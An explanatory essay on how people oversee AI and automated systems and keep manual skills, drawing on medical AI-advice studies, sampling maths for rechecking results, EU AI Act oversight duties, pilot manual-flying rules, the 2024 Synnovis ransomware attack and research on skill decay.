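In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease in a photograph, a much harder task. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explained the difference to Zewe by saying that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while an untrained person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

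The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could change. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", but they used this label for anyone who was right only when the AI was right. A student who could not recognise a disease would get the label even if they had ignored the AI.

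Doctors also seemed more likely to be deferential when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than among doctors who decided first. There were only about 19 doctors in each group, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Doctors who are good at a task get more answers right on their own, so wrong advice from AI can make them change more correct answers to wrong ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately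 put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The doctors given error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given flawed advice. Part of this gap comes from how much the good advice helped the first group. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show how much worse the errors made doctors than they would have been alone. Still, a course on AI's weaknesses was not enough to make the doctors catch the errors reliably.

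Experience helps, but wrong advice has still misled very experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These falls look much larger than Rosbach and colleagues' 7 per cent partly because they count only the cases with wrong advice.

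An overseer may also read an image correctly but fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on trainee radiologists who received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they classified the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI.

Overseers can also wrongly reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Teaching people to distrust a machine may make them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice.

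Other AI models may help people oversee work that they cannot do themselves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, after inserting errors into three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Reading a traffic light requires no medical skill, but the light works only if the other models do not make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The other models may have found the inserted errors easier to spot than the errors that language models tend to share.

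### Rechecking a random sample

People can oversee an AI system without looking at every result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people who approve each decision, people who step in when something looks wrong, and people who review a system's overall performance. Someone can review overall performance by rechecking a random sample of results.

Suppose 1 per cent of a machine's results are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen results include at least one error is

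1 − 0.99ⁿ

For the chance of seeing an error to reach 95 per cent, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The reviewer therefore has to recheck 299 results. With 50, the chance would be only about 40 per cent. The laboratory at the Mayo Clinic rechecks 14 negative cases a month, so it would need more than 21 months to recheck 299.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of them, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01*r*)ⁿ, and the sample has to be larger:

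| Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Results to recheck for a 95% chance of noticing one |
|---|---|
| All | 299 |
| Half | 598 |
| One in ten | 2,995 |
| None | No number is enough |

A reviewer who cannot recognise errors could recheck every result a laboratory has produced and find nothing wrong. The records would show thousands of checks and no errors, just as they would if the AI had made none.

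False alarms can also make real errors harder to identify. In a sample of 299, about three results would be wrong. If the reviewer mistakenly objected to 2 per cent of the correct results, there would also be about six false alarms, and somebody would have to work out which objections were justified.

Noticing one error is also easier than noticing that a machine has got worse. If the error rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, a reviewer who recognised every error would expect to find about six in 299 results instead of three. But a machine with an unchanged error rate of 1 per cent would still make six or more errors in about 8 per cent of batches that size.

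An organisation can have outside experts review its machine's work. A laboratory could send 299 randomly chosen samples to specialists elsewhere, without telling them what the machine had found, and compare the answers. Its own staff would only need to know how to choose the samples and count the disagreements. This would let a few experts oversee many machines, but it would take too long for irreversible decisions.

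### What does EU law require of the people in charge?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

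Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A diagnostic program that counted as part of a high-risk medical product would fall under the later date. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for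 AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to ensure that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed to comply were available first.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already lets people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Aircraft have their own safety rules, and conventional autoland probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI because it only follows rules that engineers wrote.

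The AI Act does not specify whether a competent overseer must be able to do the task by hand. A technician who tests a sorter with known samples could therefore qualify. So could someone who approves results without being able to recognise a wrong one, unless standards or courts interpret "competence" more strictly. The trial in Pakistan suggests that making people aware of automation bias will not be enough. Neither article requires organisations to measure how many of a system's errors their overseers catch.

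## When is it safe to let a manual skill go?

An organisation can safely give up a manual skill if the work can wait, or if something other than its own staff can take it over. Landing an aircraft does not reliably meet either condition, and laboratory work meets them only for some samples. But most skills that people have lost to machines were less critical, and keeping them all would have wasted a great deal of effort.

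### The case for letting skills go

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Fluency in Morse code stopped mattering when the telegraph lines disappeared. Car owners once had to patch tubes and set the ignition by ear, but modern engines are so reliable that few drivers know how they work.

Losing a skill can also open a job to more people. Appiah describes a Boston bakery where the bakers of the 1970s judged bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s, a more varied group of men and women ran the ovens from a screen. They earned less and knew they weren't really bakers.

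Practice has drawbacks too. A technician who spends an hour isolating tumour cells by hand has an hour less for patients' samples, and practising on a real sample may lose cells that the machine would have kept. Pilots who practise on passenger flights occasionally damage the aircraft, as the A321 crew at East Midlands did.

A person who takes over from a failing machine may do worse than the machine would. Airliner designers accept this, so if autoland has a single fault during a landing in fog, its remaining computers, not the pilots, finish the landing. The King Air crew who left Garmin's emergency system on made a similar choice.

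Appiah uses the Polish colonoscopy study to make the same point. In pooled data from 24,000 patients, AI raised detection rates by roughly 20 per cent, so he concludes that patients benefit even if their doctors get slightly worse without it. Suppose AI raises the Polish doctors' original detection rate of 28.4 per cent by a fifth, to 34.1, while their rate without AI falls to 22.4. AI would have to be unavailable for almost half of all colonoscopies before patients as a group were worse off:

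(34.1 − 28.4) ÷ (34.1 − 22.4) = 0.49

This is a strong argument for using AI, but it assumes that doctors with AI improve on their old detection rate. If AI adds a fifth to the lower rate instead, they reach 26.9 per cent, and patients are worse off even if the AI never breaks down. With AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is closer to 26.9 per cent than to the rate the argument assumes, though those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

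Some doctors would hand over more to machines. Lazarus (2026), in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, quotes a doctor whose flight had landed automatically in near-zero visibility, and who wondered how soon medicine would handle the "trickiest diagnosis" the same way. Lazarus, also a physician, rejects the comparison because a runway is fixed and the physics of landing is predictable, while a patient's problem may be ambiguous. It is also less clear in medicine who is responsible for a machine's mistake, Lazarus argues.

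Those are good reasons not to hand over whole diagnoses. But Lazarus goes too far in writing that there is no moment in medicine when a person should step aside because the machine sees better. A cell sorter that measures thousands of cells a second is a clear exception.

The comparison also leaves out how much practice people keep. Pilots hand over only a few of the hardest landings, so they stay in practice at ordinary ones. In medicine, AI often takes the routine cases and leaves people with the difficult ones.

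### Skills that people rarely use but still need

Many of Appiah's examples are skills for tasks that no longer exist. Aircraft still have to land and laboratories still have to find tumour cells, so we can learn little about those skills from the disappearance of the telegraph operator. Car repair is a closer comparison because engines still fail, but a driver can usually stop at the roadside and call a mechanic.

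*No, AI won't deskill students*, a Substack post by carlolc, argues that the worry about deskilling is about losing a capacity people still need. That is a sensible way to narrow the worry, but how often people use a skill is a poor guide to whether they need it. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) makes this point about pilots, whose flying skill is hidden until they need it.

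Belshaw also defines harmless deskilling, which he calls "unlearning", as a person's choice to give up a skill that no longer has any value to them. This definition works well for long division but less well for landing an aircraft, because the skill is also valuable to the passengers, who have no say in whether the airline maintains it. Patients are in the same position when a laboratory stops training people to recognise tumour cells.

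Appiah accepts that people must keep some skills in reserve but argues that these often "just need to exist somewhere in the system". The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigating by the stars because it worried that an enemy might jam satellite navigation. Most sailors will never need the skill, and a few who are good at it may be enough for a whole fleet.

Relying on a few experts works only if they can reach the problem in time. A skilled pilot on the ground can do little for a crew whose autopilot has just disconnected at 200 feet. A laboratory can send a sample to a specialist in another city, but that specialist can handle only a limited number. Each laboratory may also assume that another one is maintaining the skill. Unless somebody counts the experts, their number can fall to zero, as in the model of the shrinking group, without anyone deciding to give up the skill.

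### What decides whether a skill can go

Whether an organisation can do without a skill depends mostly on whether the process can stop safely, how soon someone must act, whether there is an independent second machine, whether all the machines can fail together, and how long the skill takes to rebuild.

An aircraft in the air can't stop. A go-around gives the crew more time, but they still have to land before they run out of fuel. A laboratory can usually switch off its sorter and ask for another tube of blood, though the new tube will show the patient's condition on a later day. Some samples can't be replaced, such as one taken before chemotherapy began or a tumour that a surgeon has removed. A laboratory can reduce the risk of losing such a sample by holding back part of it until the machine has finished with the rest.

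When pilots have only seconds to respond, they can rely only on skills the crew already has. A laboratory may have days to find help, but it can't start looking until somebody notices the problem. A laboratory that gives up manual separation therefore still needs a way to check the machine, such as regular tests on samples with a known number of tumour cells.

A second machine is a good substitute for a skilled person only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Autoland's duplicate computers all follow the same radio beams, so they did not protect against the bad signal at Singapore. A second cell sorter with the same antibodies and boundaries would discard the same tumour cells as the first. A laboratory that uses a different method would be a better backup.

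Even a small chance that two machines fail together removes much of the benefit of having two. Suppose each of two sorters is down on 1 per cent of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on 0.01 per cent of days, or about one day in 27 years. But if a tenth of each machine's lost days come from a shared cause that stops both, such as a power cut or a computer virus, both are down on about 0.11 per cent of days, or one day in two and a half years.

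Shared causes of failure are common. On Air France 447, ice probably blocked the tubes that supplied the airspeed readings, so having several instruments did not help. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that the WannaCry virus infected more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) in 2017. As the study's title indicates, an attack on one provider can also disrupt its neighbours, which is a problem for any hospital that plans to send them patients or samples.

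The time it takes to rebuild a skill matters because other fallbacks may be temporary. Suppose a neighbouring laboratory agrees to take all of a laboratory's samples for three months, but training someone to separate tumour cells by hand takes two years. For the remaining 21 months, no one can process the samples. The Finnish accountants also needed about two years to recover their skills. Pilots who are just out of practice could probably recover faster, but they wouldn't have time to do so during a flight on which the autopilot fails.

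Under these conditions, every airline crew still needs to be able to fly a go-around and a normal landing by hand. Many laboratories could give up separating tumour cells by hand, provided they can recognise a bad separation and have somewhere else to send their samples. An attack on a London laboratory company in 2024 tested that kind of arrangement.

### The Synnovis attack

Synnovis analyses blood and tissue for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked it with ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers or data until it pays. The attack tested whether a modern laboratory could keep going without its computers, although no AI system failed and there is no sign that the staff had lost any skills.

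SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* (2024) reports that the attack affected almost all of Synnovis's computer systems. The blood analysers could no longer identify and process samples normally, and the laboratories could not send out results electronically. Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 interconnected systems, according to a later SYNLAB update.

NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) shows how far testing fell and how slowly it recovered:

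| Week in 2024 | Testing capacity, as a share of normal | Planned operations and treatments postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 |
| 17–23 June | 45% | 205 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 |
| 15–21 July | 60% | 46 |
| 5–11 August | 85% | 13 |
| 12–18 August | 100% | 3 |

During that period, the laboratories lost the equivalent of more than four weeks of normal testing. In the first week, hospitals postponed 814 procedures, including 73 cancer treatments. Emergency departments stayed open, partly because the NHS reserved half of the remaining testing capacity for the two main hospital trusts. Hospitals elsewhere received 191 donated organs that the affected trusts would otherwise have used.

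Much of the manual work was clerical. Staff wrote results down by hand, which can lead to more mistakes, as the cybersecurity researcher Jamie MacColl noted in the NZ Herald. Trend Micro's *Synnovis Cyberattack Highlights Vulnerability of NHS Supply Chains*, citing The Guardian, reports that porters at Guy's and St Thomas' carried printed results around the hospital.

Laboratories have coped with other attacks in similar ways. *Lessons learnt in medical laboratories during a disruptive cyber-attack* describes technicians at two hospitals who entered the requested tests into the analysers by hand, one sample at a time, and faxed the results to the wards. The analysers still ran the tests, but staff needed to know how to operate them without the network and how to keep each tube with the right patient's form.

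When an American laboratory was attacked, manual skill was not enough to keep up with the number of samples. *The Downtime Menace* (2024), a set of slides from the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene, quotes the attacked laboratory's staff as writing that incoming samples "far exceeded" what they could test by hand. The staff also lost access to their quality control limits, the ranges that show whether an analyser is working properly. The attack therefore made it harder to oversee the machines as well as to replace them.

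Other NHS laboratories took some of Synnovis's urgent blood tests from GPs, and its parent company, SYNLAB, brought in staff from its other British laboratories and from 12 other countries. Even with this help, which few laboratories' parent companies could provide, capacity stayed at about 54 per cent for three weeks. Tests could not always wait for capacity to recover. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack* reported that the laboratories did not have the capacity to process the samples.

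Hospitals also found ways to avoid some tests. When they could no longer match donated blood to each patient, they used type O, which is generally safe for everyone. A fallback like this can work for one hospital but fail if many need it at once. According to Pathology in Practice's *Synnovis cyberattack*, this use of type O contributed to a national shortage.

The cyber incident disrupted tissue work much less than blood testing. By 27 June, the laboratories were examining tissue and cervical smears as normal but accepting only urgent blood tests from GPs, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). The update does not explain the difference, but it may be because people do more of the tissue work by hand and there are fewer samples.

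The delays harmed patients. King's College Hospital's trust confirmed in 2025 that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) also cites a count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, of which one caused severe harm, 14 caused moderate harm and the rest caused low harm.

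Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* gives a different count, based on data that Bloomberg obtained, of two cases of severe harm, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm. The true number may be higher than either count. Saif Abed, a former NHS doctor quoted in Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025), said that harm from delayed treatment can appear months or years later, when it is hard to trace to the attack.

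The disruption continued after the return to full capacity in August. More than 18 months after the attack, one mental health trust was still entering data by hand, which had delayed over 160,000 laboratory reports, according to Apostol in *2024 NHS Ransomware Attack Still Causes Healthcare Disruption*. BTW Media points out that a laboratory can return to nearly normal volume by concentrating on common tests while a few specialist tests remain unavailable. Tests for rare tumour cells would be easy to overlook in this way because they are such a small share of the total.

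A written fallback also doesn't help if staff don't use it. SHOT's *Laboratory Errors 2024* (2025), a British report on blood transfusion, lists emergencies in which patients waited too long for blood because staff didn't use "concessionary release". This procedure lets them issue blood that doesn't meet all of a patient's usual requirements when waiting would be more dangerous. SHOT also found that gaps in laboratory staff's knowledge were getting worse, though this could have many causes besides automation.

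### How much is a manual fallback worth?

An invented example shows how an organisation could decide whether to pay for a fallback. Suppose a laboratory has a 2 per cent chance each year of a long outage. The outage would cost £10 million, including the harm to patients, if nobody could do the work by hand, and £3 million if staff could. The fallback is then worth

0.02 × (£10 million − £3 million) = £140,000 a year

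If keeping enough people in practice costs less than £140,000 a year, the laboratory should do it. But this assumes that the staff always succeed in taking over. Write *s* for the probability that they do. If a failed takeover leaves the laboratory no worse off than having no fallback, the fallback is worth £140,000 × *s*. If it makes things worse, for example because staff mix up samples or report wrong results, and raises the cost of the outage to £12 million, the value is

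0.02 × (£10 million − £3 million × *s* − £12 million × (1 − *s*))

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Yearly value if failure costs £10 million | Yearly value if failure costs £12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £140,000 | £140,000 |
| 90% | £126,000 | £122,000 |
| 50% | £70,000 | £50,000 |
| 25% | £35,000 | £5,000 |
| 10% | £14,000 | −£22,000 |

If the practice costs £60,000 a year, it is worth paying for only if the takeover succeeds at least 43 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent if a failed attempt does extra damage. In the cases at the bottom right of the table, the laboratory would do better to tell its staff not to attempt a takeover. This is the best argument against keeping a skill with too little practice, because the laboratory may get almost nothing for its money.

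The value of a manual skill also depends on what other fallbacks exist. Suppose a contract with another laboratory would reduce the cost of an outage to £4 million. Staff who could always take over by hand would then save only another £1 million, so their skill would be worth £20,000 a year. But if half of all outages also hit the other laboratory, the skill would save £7 million in those cases and £1 million in the rest, which would raise its value to £80,000 a year.

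The 2 per cent yearly risk of an outage is the hardest number to estimate. A laboratory with that risk has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an outage, so a good record does little to show whether the true risk is 1 per cent or 4 per cent. The fallback would be worth £70,000 a year at 1 per cent and £280,000 at 4 per cent.

The person who decides may also not bear most of the cost. If £6 million of the £7 million saving would go to patients and hospitals, a manager who counts only the laboratory's own losses will value the fallback at £20,000 a year instead of £140,000, and so will cut the £60,000 practice programme.

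## How can organisations keep people able to do the work?

Organisations can keep a skill by having people use it regularly, on real work or in realistic practice, and by testing whether they still have it. Airlines have done both for decades. Hospitals are mostly still discussing this. Laboratories test staff mainly on the machines they use, so the tests may not cover the manual work those machines replaced.

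### How fast do unused skills fade?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. On average, they had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. People lost skill at mental tasks faster than at physical ones, and at tasks that demand accuracy faster than at tasks that demand speed.

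*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger review, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but it covers only skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after roughly six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

At that rate, a yearly refresher comes too late for a precise skill that people don't use in between. Picking out a single tumour cell with a glass tube is probably such a skill. Gating leukaemia samples depends more on judgement than on movement, so the newer review has little bearing on it, but the older one gives no reason to expect that skill to last longer.

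These figures are a rough guide to how often to schedule practice. They measure how much skill people lost when they stopped practising after training, so they apply less to a doctor with 28 years' experience or a pilot who still lands a plane every week.

Relearning is usually quicker than learning. In the early 1900s the psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. So a laboratory whose last specialist moved to another job three years ago is better off than one that never had a specialist, if it can get that person back.

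### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that idea was "laughable", she wrote, the company had to provide simulator practice instead.

A crude simulator can teach people how a process generally behaves, but they need a highly realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general problem-solving as well as responses to particular faults. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

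She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A company that buys a reliable machine to save labour can easily leave this training out of its budget.

Some laboratory skills cost much less to simulate than flying does. A stored file from a flow cytometer shows the same kind of dots a technologist would see for a new patient, so practising on it is almost identical to the real task, and a mistake harms nobody. Picking cells by hand is harder to simulate because the technician needs real cells and a microscope.

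### What the rules require of pilots

American and European rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. Pilots who have made fewer must meet the requirement before they carry passengers.

The rule prevents long gaps but sets a low standard. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days. Most would have met the requirement easily, but long-haul pilots' errors were about twice as large as short-haul pilots' errors.

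Simulator sessions are meant to cover situations that pilots rarely meet at work. Ong and colleagues give the European requirement as 48 hours every three years, only part of which is manual flying. In the United States, airline pilots' training must include manually flying an approach with a failed engine, recovering from a stall, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 faced.

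Pilots can get good at the test without getting better at flying. The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), warns that many of the exercises used to test pilots are so familiar that they may not measure true skill. It suggests surprising pilots with a different task, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic throttle or help from controllers. The Asiana pilot who crashed at San Francisco would have benefited from practising a very similar approach.

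### Should pilots practise with passengers on board?

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's auditors reported, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. They also found that it had no adequate way to assess pilots' manual flying skill or how well they monitored the automation. The FAA agreed with one of the audit's two recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

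In its 2022 guidance, AC 120-123, the FAA urges airlines to encourage manual flying on passenger flights. Pilots should at least occasionally fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, after considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA also wants airlines to make sure pilots on long flights with relief crews get time at the controls.

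It advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Nobody seems to have that evidence. Ebbatson found that pilots with more recent practice held their speed more steadily, but that does not show how much practice is enough.

Europe's advice is more cautious. EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that the American guidance allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations, but says airlines should first assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights.

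Neither document is binding, and EASA decided that the problem did not justify a mandatory directive. European airlines' policies therefore vary widely. Some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height. Researchers could compare pilots who fly the same type of aircraft under different policies, which would avoid the main weakness of comparing long-haul with short-haul fleets.

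### What airlines said in 2025

Sunjoo Advani, who heads International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airlines' training managers and chief pilots in late 2025. Halldale gives the number of airlines as 22 in one place and 23 in another. The results fit 23 better because they include 17 and 30 per cent, which match four and seven airlines out of 23 but no whole number out of 22.

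Thirty per cent of respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European respondents said they knew, but Advani doubted some of their answers. Seventeen per cent of airlines trained manual flying only in simulators. All the European airlines also used ordinary flights, and most respondents wanted more of this practice.

Some respondents wrote that pilots avoid practising because they fear setting off an alert in flight data monitoring, which airlines use to find flights that strayed outside normal limits. Others wrote that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights. One observed that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they need it more. These were written comments from managers, so they do not show how many pilots feel this way.

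The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants airlines to use flight data to see whether manual flying leads to larger deviations, but pilots who fear that alerts from this data will count against them may leave the autopilot on. An airline could let its training department study overall patterns in the data without pilots' names, and contact individual pilots only about serious deviations.

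Advani also described flight data, separate from the survey, from one airline outside Europe. On approach, 25 to 30 per cent of its pilots began using the rudder heavily after they disconnected the autopilot. Pilots seldom need much rudder on approach unless there is a crosswind or a failed engine. The landings were not necessarily bad, and without older data from the same airline, nobody can tell whether its pilots had lost a skill or had always flown this way.

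### Five recommendations for hospitals

Ong and colleagues, whose team included Lufthansa's flight safety staff, drew five recommendations for medicine from aviation:

1. Measure how well doctors perform without AI, and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice.
2. Teach trainees basic skills before they start using AI.
3. Define what doctors need to know about AI and its weaknesses.
4. Run regular simulations in which the AI fails, and introduce unannounced breaks from AI.
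5. Make sure doctors understand what their AI system is doing well enough to know when to stop using it.

For the last of these, they borrow a rule from aviation that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

Ong and colleagues justify their first recommendation by arguing that nobody can assess deskilling without measurements. Their one example of a service that already takes them is Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. They also suggest "manual proficiency quotas", a surprising lesson to take from aviation, since the FAA advises airlines against quotas that lack scientific support.

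A quota also means that doctors will miss some adenomas they would have found with AI. If AI raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma from 28.4 to 34.1 per cent, a doctor who does 50 of 500 colonoscopies a year without it would find adenomas in about three fewer patients a year (50 × 5.7 per cent). To make up for this, practising without AI would have to raise detection in the other 450 colonoscopies by about 0.6 percentage points. That is small compared with the six-point fall in the Polish study, but nobody has shown that practice would produce such a gain.

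Fifty colonoscopies are also too few to show whether one doctor is getting worse. If the doctor's true detection rate were 28.4 per cent, the measured rate could easily be 12 points higher or lower by chance. Ten doctors together would do 500, which narrows the range to about four points either way and could reveal a decline across the department. To test individuals, a hospital would do better to show every doctor the same recorded videos, in which experts have already identified the growths. Using recordings also means that no patient has to go without the benefit of AI during the test.

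Clinicians can practise unaided without patients losing the AI's help, at least on tasks that involve judging an image. Health Education England advises hospitals to consider whether to hide the AI's output while clinicians make their own assessment. The clinician records an answer, then looks at the AI's and reconsiders. Every case provides practice, but takes longer. In Xu's experiment, doctors who made their own diagnosis first also seemed less likely to defer to the AI. The method doesn't work for colonoscopy unless the doctor examines the bowel twice.

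### Surprise breaks and false advice

An unannounced break from AI tests whether people can work without it, but not whether they notice when it is wrong. Organisations can test that with the reliance drills described in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). In a drill, investigators deliberately give a user faulty AI advice and see whether the user rejects it.

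A user who follows the drill's false advice may harm somebody, so Hunter and colleagues want investigators to identify and correct any such harm. Hospitals could run the drill more safely by using old cases, or by holding every result until a second person has checked it. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff who expect to be tricked may become anxious, and that some may turn to AI tools from the internet that their employer does not monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose of the drills afterwards. For people who rely too much on the AI, the remedies range from a warning to removing AI from the workplace.

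Drills may also teach people to distrust good advice. If a hospital inserted errors into one case in ten when the AI was normally wrong in one in a hundred, staff would learn to expect far more mistakes than the system makes. Bainbridge made the same objection to artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert. Running only a few drills, then telling staff clearly how often the real system fails, would reduce this problem.

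### Have hospitals adopted any of this?

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. No named hospital appears to have published results from minimum unaided practice or surprise breaks, apart from the British eye screening programme, which tests its graders for quality in general.

Some leaders are still working out which skills to protect. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked a conference in New York, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

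Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, described a similar, earlier worry at the same conference. Surgeons who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen, and Chehade wondered how they would deal with complications. Fifteen to 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill for ever. But hospitals could not safely have dropped the skill at the start, because patients who had complications during those years still needed a surgeon who could do open surgery.

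Professional bodies have concentrated on training. Pedersen and colleagues mention that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites an editorial from the field's world federation that calls for courses to preserve scanning without AI. The guidelines acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among people who do these scans.

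Trainees seem willing to wait before using AI. In *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American doctors learning colonoscopy, nearly 82 per cent wanted every training programme to offer experience with AI, but most thought it should start in the second year or later. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, lung specialists in ten countries broadly supported measures against deskilling, though most worked in places that had barely begun to use AI. Such surveys can show whether staff would accept a measure, but they can't show whether it works.

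No trial appears to have tested whether any of these measures preserves skill. Most trials of AI in colonoscopy could not have tested this. The randomised trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* all measured detection while the AI was on, and none tested the doctors afterwards without it. A hospital group could test the effect of practice by randomly assigning some departments to monthly practice without AI, then testing doctors in every department on the same videos a year later.

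### What laboratories already have to do

In American laboratories, federal rules known as CLIA require a supervisor to assess each person who runs complex tests on patients' samples at least twice in their first year of testing and at least once a year after that. The supervisor watches them run a test and maintain the instrument, reviews their records and results, and tests how they solve problems. The supervisor also has them analyse samples for which the laboratory already has an answer, some of which may be disguised and mixed in with the ordinary work.

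For many common tests, laboratories must also join a proficiency testing scheme, in which an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. Staff must treat these samples like patients' samples, and must not send them to another laboratory or discuss the results with one before the deadline. This requirement does not cover counting tumour cells in blood or gating leukaemia samples. For such tests, a laboratory must check its accuracy at least twice a year but can choose how, for example by exchanging samples with another laboratory.

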